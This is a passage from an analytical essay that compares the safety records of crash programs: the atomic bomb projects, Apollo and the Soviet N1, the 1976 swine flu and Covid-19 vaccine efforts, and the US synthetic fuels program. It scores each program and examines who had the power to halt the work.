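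Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor agency also injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, telling almost none of them what it was. They exposed the patients to help protect workers, by learning how fast the body excretes plutonium so that a urine test could show how much a worker had absorbed. The safety score excludes these injections because they were deliberate.

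### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Great heat can make light nuclei fuse, which releases energy. The physicist Edward Teller asked what would happen if a fission bomb heated the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause others, the reaction might spread around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took this concern to his colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. In an interview for the oral history archive Web of Stories, Teller dated the concern to discussions at Berkeley, which took place in 1942. He recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, told the senior physicist Arthur Compton, and that Compton thought it serious enough to be a main argument for setting up a separate laboratory.

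The fullest early calculation to become public is by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. For each temperature *T*, they compared how fast hot air would lose energy with how fast fusion would supply it:

*S*(*T*) = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

The reaction can spread only if *S*, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, falls below 1. Where a value was uncertain, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" uses one that makes ignition look more likely. It assumes that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide, although later measurements suggest that the true rate is at most about half of that. It also assumes that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any plausible reaction would give. For energy losses, it counts mainly the radiation that fast electrons emit when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation,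 so it escapes and cannot keep the reaction going.

Even on these assumptions, *S* stayed above 1, but it fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). The three physicists called this "disquieting", since 1.6 is a thin margin for ruling out the end of the world.

The margin was much wider at temperatures a bomb could reach. Los Alamos physicists found that losses would exceed gains by a factor of 60 even at 3 MeV, which is more than 100 times hotter than a fission bomb. The bomb would also have to heat a large volume. Fusion in nitrogen throws out fast particles that travel about 57 meters through air, so a smaller fireball would lose their energy to the cold air outside. Heating a ball of air with that radius to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the plutonium core of the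 Trinity bomb weighed about 6 kilograms. The thousand-tonne figure assumes that all the energy would go into the air, but the physicists expected at most 1 percent to do so.

In a large fireball, hot electrons would also pass energy to the light around them, cooling the air faster and making ignition less likely. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wanted more work done because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

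That document dates from August 1946, 13 months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the physicists had established before the test. Inside Science reports that they had ruled out ignition by then. Some of them joked about it in the last minutes before the explosion. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so startled by the length of the flash that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

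Compton later spoke of accepting odds of about three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. His account is doubtful, because the calculation compared rates of energy loss and gain, which doesn't produce a probability. The real risk was that the physicists had made a mistake or overlooked a reaction. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Decades later he told Web of Stories that measurements at Oak Ridge and new calculations had moved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". Those figures describe his confidence, and he didn't explain how he derived them.

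Most of the checking came later. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a physicist who would soon win the Nobel Prize, wrote a letter raising concerns about an underwater test planned for that summer. He objected that the case for taking even a slight risk of this kind looked very weak to an outsider. Los Alamos forwarded the letter to Groves. In 1975 a magazine article warned of an "ultimate catastrophe", and officials asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to look at the question again. Its director replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), using computer models and measured reaction rates that the wartime physicists had lacked.

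Livermore's staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, nearly 20,000 times as powerful as Trinity, and set the nitrogen reaction rate far above anything measured. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. They also simulated a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and the reactions in the water added 0.006 percent. Batzel concluded that ignition of the air or the sea was "completely impossible".

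The wartime physicists were right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and their work is the clearest case of a crash program checking for a civilization-ending accident before it acted. They were also lucky that the question depended on some of the best-understood forces in physics. Los Alamos made a serious mistake about a similar question in 1954. Its designers assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing, and the Castle Bravo test exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Overlooking a reaction in this way could also have undermined the ignition calculation. Because that calculation was reassuring, nobody learned whether the program would have stopped if it had shown a serious risk.

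### Mayak and the Techa River

The Soviet program had less reason to worry that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because several American bombs had exploded before its first test in August 1949. Its record with workers and people living nearby was far worse. The program made its plutonium at a secret complex in the southern Urals, now called Mayak, whose first reactor started in June 1948.

The Soviet bomb program failed to protect its workers even by the standards of the time. Its rules allowed them about 30 rem a year, much the same as the American limit, but the average dose at the Mayak reactor in 1949 was about 94 rem, roughly three times that. Early that year, corrosion of the aluminum tubes that held the fuel forced the managers to unload the reactor. Uranium was too scarce to replace the fuel, so workers pulled out tens of thousands of highly radioactive pieces, sorted them by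 hand and put the usable ones back. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, joined in the sorting. Doctors eventually diagnosed well over a thousand Mayak workers with chronic radiation sickness, which appears after repeated high doses.

The complex also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream used for drinking, washing and watering their animals. The program did this rather than wait for better waste storage to be built. Between 1949 and 1956, the complex released about 2.75 million curies into the river, most of it in 1950 and 1951. About 28,000 people lived along the river. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 of them, many of them years after the worst of the dumping. Long-term studies of the villagers have found that leukemia and other cancers increase with radiation dose.

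Mayak later stored its most radioactive waste in underground steel tanks, which needed constant cooling. One tank's cooling failed and nobody repaired it. The liquid evaporated, leaving dry salts that exploded on 29 September 1957 with a force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. The blast released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close by, but about a tenth drifted some 300 kilometers to the northeast, and the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years. The Soviet government did not admit to the accident until 1989, so most of these figures are reconstructions.

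### The Windscale reactors

British engineers first considered copying Hanford's water-cooled reactors. These needed a huge supply of very pure water and a remote site, because the chain reaction could speed up if a reactor lost its water. Britain had few such sites. A reactor cooled by pressurized gas would have avoided the problem but taken longer to develop. To save time, the engineers chose to blow ordinary air through a block of graphite containing the uranium fuel and up a chimney. They built two of these reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, and the first started in October 1950.

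The design left hot uranium and graphite, both of which can burn, in a stream of air. The physicist John Cockcroft heard of radioactive particles around an American reactor and insisted on filters, which some colleagues called "Cockcroft's follies". The chimneys were already going up by then, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, more than 100 meters above the ground.

Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape suddenly as heat. The British understood this effect poorly when they designed the reactors, partly because the United States had stopped sharing its nuclear research in 1946. After an unexpected release of heat in 1952, the operators began to warm the graphite from time to time to release the energy gradually. But the designers had placed the thermometers for normal running, so the thermometers could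 miss the hottest parts of the graphite during this procedure.

On 7 October 1957, the operators began one of these treatments. The temperature seemed to fall too soon, so they heated the core again the next day. Some fuel probably overheated and burst, and the air then fed a fire that the staff found only on 10 October. Fans made the fire worse, and carbon dioxide had no effect. On 11 October they poured in water, despite the risk of an explosion, and shut off the air, which put the fire out.

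The filters caught most of the radioactive particles but let much of the iodine vapor through. At least 20,000 curies of iodine escaped, and the government banned milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. According to later estimates, the release caused up to about 240 cancers. Without the filters that Cockcroft had demanded, the number would probably have been much higher. This was a rare case in which one person's late and costly objection improved safety in a hurried program.

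### The crash and the plants it left behind

Several of the worst accidents happened after the programs had built their bombs. The Mayak tank exploded eight years after the first Soviet test, and Windscale burned five years after the first British one. By 1957 the Windscale reactors were also making material for a hydrogen bomb, which Britain was hurrying to test before an international ban, so a second crash program was partly to blame for the fire. Hanford's best-known release, a secret experiment in December 1949, came after the Manhattan Project had ended. Daghlian's and Slotin's deaths, the Trinity fallout, Hanford's releases in 1945, the early doses at Mayak and the first dumping in the Techa all occurred during the original crash programs.

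Accidental chain reactions in processing plants also began only after all three programs had finished. The first known case was in March 1953, and by 1999 there had been 22 in the Soviet Union and Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan, seven of them at Mayak. Around 1960 the Soviet Union and the United States were each having about one a year. Production had grown enormously, but attention to this danger had not kept up. Nearly all Soviet process vessels had shapes that held a lot of material but made a chain reaction easier to start. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them, and accidents had become much rarer.

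Stopping the count at the first bomb test would therefore miss some of the danger that haste creates, but counting everything that later happened in a program's buildings would blame the program for other people's decisions. The scores below count harm from a program's own years, including illness that appeared later. They count later accidents only where a hurried design choice from those years was a main cause. The Windscale fire qualifies. The Mayak explosion is less clear because the tank was built after 1949, but leaving it out would not change the Soviet verdict.

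| Program | Safety score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Partly met | It had fewer ordinary injuries than industry and checked for atmospheric ignition, but two experimenters died and it exposed neighbors without warning. |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Not met | Average doses at its reactor were three times its own limit, and it dumped waste into a river that people drank from. |
| British atomic bomb | Partly met | It had no known radiation deaths before its first test, but its hurried reactor design led to the 1957 fire. |

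The two middle verdicts are open to dispute. A reader who considers any radiation death a failure would move the Manhattan Project to "not met". The British program would score "met" if the count stopped in 1952, and "not met" if the fire outweighed the earlier record.

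## Programs that made safety an explicit target: Apollo and two vaccine programs

Safety was an explicit requirement in Apollo and the two American vaccine programs. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Vaccines are given to healthy people, so a vaccine that injures many of them has failed. The bomb programs also limited radiation doses, but their sponsors would have counted a working weapon as a success regardless of the harm to the people who made it. The Soviet crewed lunar program is a useful comparison because it had the same task as Apollo.

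The NASA engineer Harry Jones (2015) points out in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that safety ranked third even in Kennedy's goal, after the landing and the deadline.

### Putting a number on "safely"

NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives two targets for a landing mission: a 0.90 probability of success and a 0.999 probability that the crew would survive. The second allows one lost crew in 1,000 missions. Engineers divided the first target among the parts of the vehicle. A landing needed every part to work, so if failures are independent, the probability of success is the product of the parts' reliabilities:

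*P* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ

The program's specification required a reliability of 0.95 for each of the three rocket stages, 0.99 for the rocket's guidance unit, 0.96 for the main spacecraft and 0.98 for the lander. Those figures multiply to 0.80, so the program could have met them all and still missed its overall target. When NASA used the reliabilities in its contracts instead, it calculated 0.73 for mission success and 0.96 for crew survival. The second figure is higher because astronauts can survive many failures by aborting the flight. Still, 0.96 means one lost crew in 25, which is 40 times the risk the target allowed. The contract figures were also only promises, and they left out ground equipment.

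A better-known and much more pessimistic estimate comes from a NASA study that, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The agency's head feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended such work. Elsewhere Jones blames the result on estimates of component failure rates that were too high. Small errors in those rates matter a great deal when a machine has many parts. A machine that needs all 1,000 of its parts to work will work 90 percent of the time if each part has a reliability of 0.9999, but only 5 percent of the time if each has a reliability of 0.997.

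The story may be exaggerated. Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners*, introduce it with the words "Legend has it", and NASA was still multiplying reliabilities in 1965, four years into the program. But Stamatelatos and colleagues agree with Jones that the agency largely stopped calculating the risk of whole missions and didn't resume until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Its engineers instead listed the ways each component could fail and what would follow. That method finds weak points but gives no overall probability to compare with 0.999.

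If "less than 5 percent" meant the chance that a given landing mission would succeed, the flight record shows it was wrong. Six of the seven missions that set out to land did so. If each had a 5 percent chance, the probability of at least six successes would be about one in ten million. With the 1965 figure of 0.73, it would be about 40 percent. NASA's leaders were right to distrust the low estimate, but they seem to have had a poor reason for dropping the method, namely how its results would look.

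### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad at Cape Kennedy. They were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight on 21 February. Technicians had sealed them in the capsule and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above atmospheric pressure, so it held more than five times as much oxygen as it would have with ordinary air. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc near the floor, and within seconds the pressure split the cabin open.

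According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the innermost of three hatches opened inward and took 90 seconds to open even under ideal conditions. The fire raised the pressure inside, which held the hatch shut and trapped the crew. All three men died from breathing toxic gases. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open the hatches, and the first doctors arrived about seven minutes after that.

According to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, medical researcher Emmanuel Roth warned NASA in 1964 that most fabrics, even supposedly flameproof ones, would burn violently in pure oxygen. He advised against putting combustible materials in the cabin. NASA still classed the rehearsal as non-hazardous because the rocket held no fuel, and its safety organizations did not review the test.

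The investigators' report, the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* (Apollo 204 was the mission's official name), calls the test conditions "extremely hazardous". The board found no fire, rescue or medical teams on hand and no procedure for a fire inside the cabin. It also found signs of haste:

- When the contractor delivered the spacecraft, it had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders. NASA and the contractor issued another 623 afterwards.
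- The test team received 209 pages of revised procedures on the evening before the test. The board decided that the revision hadn't contributed to the fire, but it left people too little time to learn the procedures.
- Staff had to complete and sign a list of conditions before the test could begin. Nobody did, and the test went ahead on an oral agreement.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences wanted to know how so many engineers had overlooked the danger. Its *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) gives only one explanation, that NASA thought it had removed every source of ignition. The committee concluded that years of using pure oxygen without a disaster had led to "overconfidence and complacency". Hundreds of uneventful tests had given the Los Alamos experimenters the same false sense of safety.

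The organization of the work made the mistake more likely. Rice's *Apollo Experience Report* (1975) describes the safety office at NASA's Houston center before the fire as small and advisory. This arrangement had worked on earlier programs, where everyone knew everyone else. But Apollo grew quickly while the office did not, and the office lost track of what the engineers and test crews were doing.

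After the fire, NASA's Houston center put most of its safety staff into one office that reported to the center's director, and hired experienced engineers to support it. The office assessed the risks of every mission. Each hazard had to be removed through an engineering or procedural change, or accepted by both the safety office and the spacecraft program office. Rice worked for NASA, so his praise for the new system deserves some skepticism, but he describes the old system's failings frankly.

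NASA also replaced the three-part hatch with one that opened in three seconds, and it strictly limited flammable material. It kept pure oxygen for flight, where the pressure was much lower and a single gas made the system lighter and simpler. Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?* explains that the danger came from high pressure on the ground. The designer Max Faget therefore proposed a 60:40 mixture of oxygen and another gas for launch, and NASA adopted an oxygen-nitrogen mixture.

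The first crew flew in October 1968, nearly 20 months late. The fire caused only part of the delay, since the lander was behind schedule anyway. In May 1967 NASA raised its estimate of Apollo's cost by $472 million to $23.19 billion, largely because of the longer launch schedule. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare, so the original schedule had more slack than the rush of January 1967 suggested.

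### Apollo 13 and the flight record

The new safety system missed a flaw in one of Apollo 13's oxygen tanks. The tank's heater had two switches that were supposed to cut the current if the tank got too hot. The switches were designed for a 28-volt supply, but the launch site's equipment ran at 65 volts. During ground work before the launch, the higher voltage fused the switches shut, so the heater stayed on and damaged the insulation on wires inside the tank.

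Two days into the flight, in April 1970, the crew turned on the tank's fans. The wires short-circuited, the insulation caught fire and the tank burst, damaging the other oxygen tank. The three astronauts survived by using the lander as a lifeboat. The Apollo 13 Review Board blamed "an unusual combination of mistakes" and a "somewhat deficient and unforgiving design". Rice concedes that Apollo 13 was "perhaps" an exception to NASA's record of identifying hazards.

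Apollo made 11 crewed flights with three astronauts each, and everyone aboard returned alive. This perfect record in flight is weak evidence that Apollo met its target of a 0.999 chance of crew survival per flight. If the true chance is *s*, the chance of 11 flights without a loss is *s*¹¹. At 0.999 this is 99 percent. At 0.96, the figure NASA derived from its contracts in 1965, it is 64 percent. The record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the target as at a risk 40 times as high. Even a survival chance of 0.77 would have produced 11 safe flights more than 5 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance was at least 0.999, NASA would have had to fly about 3,000 missions without losing a crew.

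Counting only flights also leaves out deaths on the ground. SpaceRef includes the fire and the later flights of Apollo hardware to the Skylab space station and a Soviet spacecraft, which gives one fatal failure in 16. Adding Apollo 13, a near miss, raises that to one in eight. Four other astronauts died in training-jet crashes between 1964 and 1967, although two of them were preparing for Gemini, an earlier program.

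### The Soviet Moon rocket

The Soviet Union secretly tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon using a rocket called the N1. Its first stage had 30 engines, compared with five on the American Saturn V. If each engine works 99 percent of the time, all five will work together 95 percent of the time, but all 30 only 74 percent. The designers therefore gave the N1 a control system that could shut down faulty engines and keep the rocket flying on the rest.

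NASA fired complete Saturn V first stages on test stands before flying them. To save time and money, the Soviet program never built a stand for the N1's first stage. Its engineers also could not test each engine and then fly it, because some of the valves worked only once. They test-fired a sample from each batch and installed the others. The head of testing, Leonid Voskresensky, argued for building a first-stage stand, but the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, overruled him.

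All four launches failed while the first stage was still firing:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | A fire broke out in the tail, and the control system shut down all the engines after about 70 seconds. |
| 3 July 1969 | An engine's oxygen pump exploded just after liftoff. The rocket fell back and destroyed the launch pad. |
| 27 June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up after about 50 seconds. |
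| 23 November 1972 | An explosion destroyed the rocket after about 107 seconds, shortly before the first stage was due to separate. |

The four flights are stronger evidence of a high failure rate than the eleven are of a low one. By the same 95 percent standard, four failures in a row imply a failure rate above 47 percent, assuming that the odds did not change between launches. A ground test of the whole stage would probably have exposed some of the faults, since fires and pump failures can happen on the ground, but it would not have shown how the rocket rolled in flight.

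The four launches carried no cosmonauts and caused no known deaths. In the first two failures, the escape system pulled the capsule clear. The Soviet authorities were also cautious about a separate plan to send a crew around the Moon without landing. In November 1968 an uncrewed test ship, Zond 6, lost its cabin air and crashed on its return. Officials kept cosmonauts off the next flight, although they knew that Americans might reach the Moon first, as Apollo 8 did that December.

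Soviet officials had been less careful with Soyuz, a spacecraft for Earth orbit that shared much of its design with the lunar ships. None of its three uncrewed tests went as planned, but they launched Vladimir Komarov in April 1967 anyway. His parachute failed and he died. His death does not count here because Soyuz had its own missions. The lunar program's main safety goal was to bring a cosmonaut back from the Moon alive, and the program ended before it could try. "Never tested" is therefore the fairest score. The ground work alone might earn a "partly met", but that score would depend on a secretive state having disclosed its accidents.

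### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza, and laboratories identified a virus resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. It had infected perhaps 200 other soldiers. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Manufacturers ran trials on several thousand people over the spring and summer. The checks caught one serious mistake, when a company made about two million doses against the wrong strain. But the companies' insurers refused to cover injury claims, and production stalled until August, when Congress made the federal government liable for them.

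Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people died after receiving shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and several states suspended their programs. Investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine. When millions of old people are vaccinated, some will die soon afterwards by chance, so a few deaths are weak evidence of harm unless they exceed the number expected.

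In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Most patients recover, but some die or remain disabled. Because the illness is rare, health officials could see that vaccinated people were getting it more often than chance would explain. They suspended the program on 16 December, after 11 weeks and about 45 million vaccinations.

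Epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that had proposed the program, later estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all. In 2003 a committee of the Institute of Medicine found that the evidence favored a causal link. The trials were very unlikely to detect the problem, because at that rate a trial that vaccinates 5,000 people has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing even one extra case.

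A risk of 1 in 100,000 would have been worth taking for protection in a pandemic, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the program for a later health secretary, criticized the government for combining two decisions in March, whether to produce the vaccine and whether to use it. Russell Alexander, one of the government's expert advisers, had been more inclined to stockpile the doses and wait for the virus to reappear. The summer passed without an outbreak, which gave officials plenty of time to reconsider, but they had not agreed on what evidence would make them hold back.

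### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine program, began in May 2020. Some people now want a "Warp Speed for AI", so it matters which steps the program shortened and which it kept.

Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases, first on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on thousands, and analyze each phase before paying for the next. They prepare for mass production near the end. Warp Speed paid companies to make doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money, but nobody would receive the doses. Companies also overlapped the trial phases, which did shift some risk onto volunteers, because larger groups began receiving a vaccine before companies had all the results from the smaller trials. Earlier research on related coronaviruses also saved time.

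The program kept the large randomized trials, in which volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo by chance, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the infection rate in the vaccine group to that in the placebo group. The groups were about equal in size, so using the numbers of cases gives nearly the same result. For Pfizer's vaccine this is 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent.

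| Vaccine | Volunteers | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | about 43,500 | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | about 30,400 | 11 | 185 | 94% |
| Johnson & Johnson | about 44,300 | 116 | 348 | 67% |

The Johnson & Johnson figures cover only moderate and severe illness, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Pfizer paid for its own trial and took part in Warp Speed through an advance order for doses.

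The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, also kept its power to refuse them. It wanted half of the volunteers in a trial to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, reasoning that serious reactions usually begin within six weeks. This made authorization before the November 2020 presidential election practically impossible. The White House objected, but the FDA published the standard in October and held to it. It authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021.

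These trials were large, but they could miss very rare harms. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, which gave a roughly 20 percent chance of seeing a single extra case of a 1-in-100,000 harm. Monitoring after release found several:

- **Inflammation of the heart.** The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines caused this mostly in young men. CDC researchers counted about 106 reports per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among males aged 16 and 17. Most patients recovered quickly.
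- **Blood clots with low platelets.** By spring 2022 officials had confirmed 60 cases after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, nine of them fatal, or about three cases per million doses. Regulators had paused its use for ten days in April 2021, after the first six cases. In May 2022 they restricted it to people who could not or would not take another vaccine.
- **Guillain-Barré syndrome.** The condition that ended the 1976 program appeared more often than expected after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine too.

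In October 2020, a volunteer in Johnson & Johnson's trial developed a clot in the brain. The company paused the trial, but investigators found no clear cause and let it resume. Later tests suggested that he had the rare clotting disorder that was eventually linked to the vaccine. The pause worked as intended, but one case was not enough to identify the danger.

The program's worst manufacturing failure was at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore. The plant made the active ingredients of both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, and in early 2021 AstraZeneca's contaminated Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses. The FDA had not yet authorized the plant to supply Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, so the spoiled doses did not reach patients. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine from the plant was wasted. Officials had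 known of quality problems there in 2020 but relied on the plant because they needed the capacity.

### Who could stop the work

Some of these differences in safety may be due to whether anyone outside the chain of command could stop the work and what evidence they needed to do so.

| Program | Who could stop it | Evidence | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo before the fire | Program managers, with advice from the safety office | A test's hazard class, which depended on whether the rocket held fuel | Let the fatal test go ahead |
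| Apollo after the fire | NASA managers, with a stronger safety office | A risk assessment for each mission | Fixed or formally accepted known hazards |
| Soviet crewed lunar program | Chief designers and state commissions | Results of uncrewed flights | Kept crews off Moon flights but kept launching the N1 without a full-stage test |
| Swine flu vaccination | The health officials running it | Reports of illness after vaccination | Stopped after 11 weeks |
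| Operation Warp Speed | Trial monitors and the FDA | Trial data, plant inspections and reports after release | Paused trials, waited for follow-up and restricted a vaccine |

Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo*, describes how the American military had given quality inspectors on missile programs their own reporting channels before 1967, to protect them from pressure by contractors and officials. Apollo's safety office needed similar independence before the fire, and even afterwards its independence was limited because it remained inside NASA. Jones (2015), in *Success Factors in Human Space Programs*, notes that NASA also controlled the investigation, since its head set up a review board staffed largely by NASA and kept outsiders from the evidence. An outside safety panel followed, but it could only advise.

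Warp Speed had the strongest safeguards. The boards that monitored its trials did not answer to the officials who wanted doses quickly, and the FDA had legal authority to reject a vaccine. The FDA also announced its standard before the results came in, which made it harder to loosen that standard for a promising vaccine.

The swine flu program is the best evidence that being able to halt a program is not enough to make it safe. Officials stopped the vaccinations fairly quickly once they saw a signal of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but by then 45 million people had received the vaccine. A rule that kept the doses in storage until the virus spread would have prevented every case of Guillain-Barré that the program caused. That rule would also have been risky, because a fast pandemic could have killed many people before the doses reached them.

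Waiting might also have led to more deaths in 2020 if the vaccine worked, since Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day by December. The two-month rule was defensible because manufacturing continued during the follow-up period and the first doses were ready soon after authorization. Waiting for safety evidence does less harm when a program can prepare to deploy its product in the meantime.

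Four programs are too few to show that giving an independent body the power to stop work caused the better outcomes. Vaccine developers had decades of regulation and clinical trials behind them, while Apollo's engineers were building machines nobody had flown before. Apollo's record after 1967 may also owe as much to a better spacecraft as to a stronger safety office. Still, it is hard to explain the fire without pointing to the lack of an independent review, because the danger was known and NASA could have avoided it cheaply.

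Two of the scores depend on how strictly one reads the goal. Regulators call a vaccine safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, and by that standard the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines would earn Warp Speed a "met". Johnson & Johnson's vaccine lowers the score because the FDA restricted it over a sometimes fatal side effect. The swine flu program would rise to "partly met" if it got credit for stopping, but that seems too generous, since hundreds of healthy people fell seriously ill from a vaccine against an epidemic that never came.

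| Program | Safety score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Partly met | Every crew that flew came home, but three astronauts died in a ground test that NASA had wrongly classed as non-hazardous. |
| Soviet crewed lunar program | Never tested | All four N1 rockets failed without a crew aboard, and no cosmonaut flew to the Moon. |
| Swine flu vaccination | Not met | The vaccine caused roughly 450 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome before officials stopped the program. |
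| Operation Warp Speed | Partly met | Large trials and regulators kept serious harm rare, but one of the three authorized vaccines caused fatal blood clots. |

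## Programs that ended before their promises were tested: synthetic fuels and missile defense

The Soviet lunar program ended before it could show whether it would bring a cosmonaut home. Two American programs of the 1980s also stopped far short of what their sponsors had promised. The synthetic fuels program was meant to replace about an eighth of the oil the country used, but it produced a handful of plants. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to stop nuclear missiles, but by 1993 it had put no defenses into service. Neither program had a famous disaster, but they built too little for that to be good evidence of safety.

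### Two million barrels a day

Synthetic fuels are substitutes for oil and natural gas, made mostly from coal and oil shale. After the Iranian Revolution of 1979 pushed up oil prices, President Carter proposed an $88 billion effort to produce them. The *Energy Security Act* (1980) set production targets equivalent to at least 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress made slightly less than $20 billion available immediately and planned to release the rest later.

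The law created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to get private companies to build the plants. According to Resources for the Future's *Whither Synfuels*, the Corporation's preferred tool was the price guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the market price fell below an agreed level. It could also guarantee loans, and could build its own plants only as a last resort.

The production targets were never realistic. Hans Landsberg's *The Death of Synfuels* (Resources for the Future) estimated that a plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and nobody had built one. The 1987 target of 500,000 barrels a day required ten such plants. The 1992 target required forty, which would have cost $140 billion to $180 billion. The Congressional Research Service (1983) judged that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, or 6 to 12 percent of the target, would be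 a major accomplishment.

Four projects with federal support were still alive in early 1986:

| Project | Product | Federal support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool Water, California | Gas from coal, burned to make electricity | $120 million price guarantee | Running since 1984 |
| Dow, Louisiana | Gas from coal | $620 million price guarantee | Under construction |
| Union Oil, Colorado | Oil from shale | $400 million price guarantee | Not yet working because of technical faults |
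| Great Plains, North Dakota | Gas from coal | $1.5 billion loan guarantee | Running, but its owners had abandoned it to the government |

The Corporation backed only Cool Water and Dow. The Energy Department had arranged the support for the other two, Great Plains and Union, and both projects were under way before the Corporation existed. Resources for the Future's *Synfuels* (1983) gives their planned output as the equivalent of 22,000 barrels of oil a day for Great Plains and 10,000 for Union. Even at full capacity, they would together have supplied about 6 percent of the 1987 target.

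Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies dropped out because they no longer expected to sell synthetic fuel at a profit. Bad management also hurt the program. Landsberg complained that the Corporation's managers behaved like investment bankers, checking whether applicants were creditworthy instead of asking what the country could learn from each plant. The Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for the program, and Stine lists environmental problems among the reasons it ended. In 1984 Congress cut the Corporation's spending authority by nearly half and dropped the production target. In December 1985 Reagan signed a bill that closed the Corporation in April 1986.

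### Energy security and safe plants

The program's main aim was energy security, meaning less dependence on imported oil. It missed that aim, which counts here as part of its technical goal because the security goal concerns theft and sabotage. The government wanted private industry to take up synthetic fuels widely, and the law had a section on public access to the Corporation's information. Companies had trade secrets to protect, but the program had no security or secrecy goal.

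The synthetic fuels program had a safety goal. Congress wanted the fuel produced "in an environmentally acceptable manner" and required companies that received aid to draw up plans to monitor emissions that might harm health. Landsberg expected the plants to operate at temperatures above 1,000°F and pressures of 3,000 pounds per square inch, with untested technology and poorly understood environmental effects. Some of the liquids produced by heating coal cause cancer.

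There is little evidence on how well the plants met these conditions. Landsberg reported that Cool Water was making gas and electricity in an environmentally acceptable way. Great Plains had trouble keeping its sulfur emissions within its state permit limits. It is impossible to tell from either plant how dozens of larger ones would have performed, especially if companies had hurried to finish them by 1987.

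### A shield with a shrinking purpose

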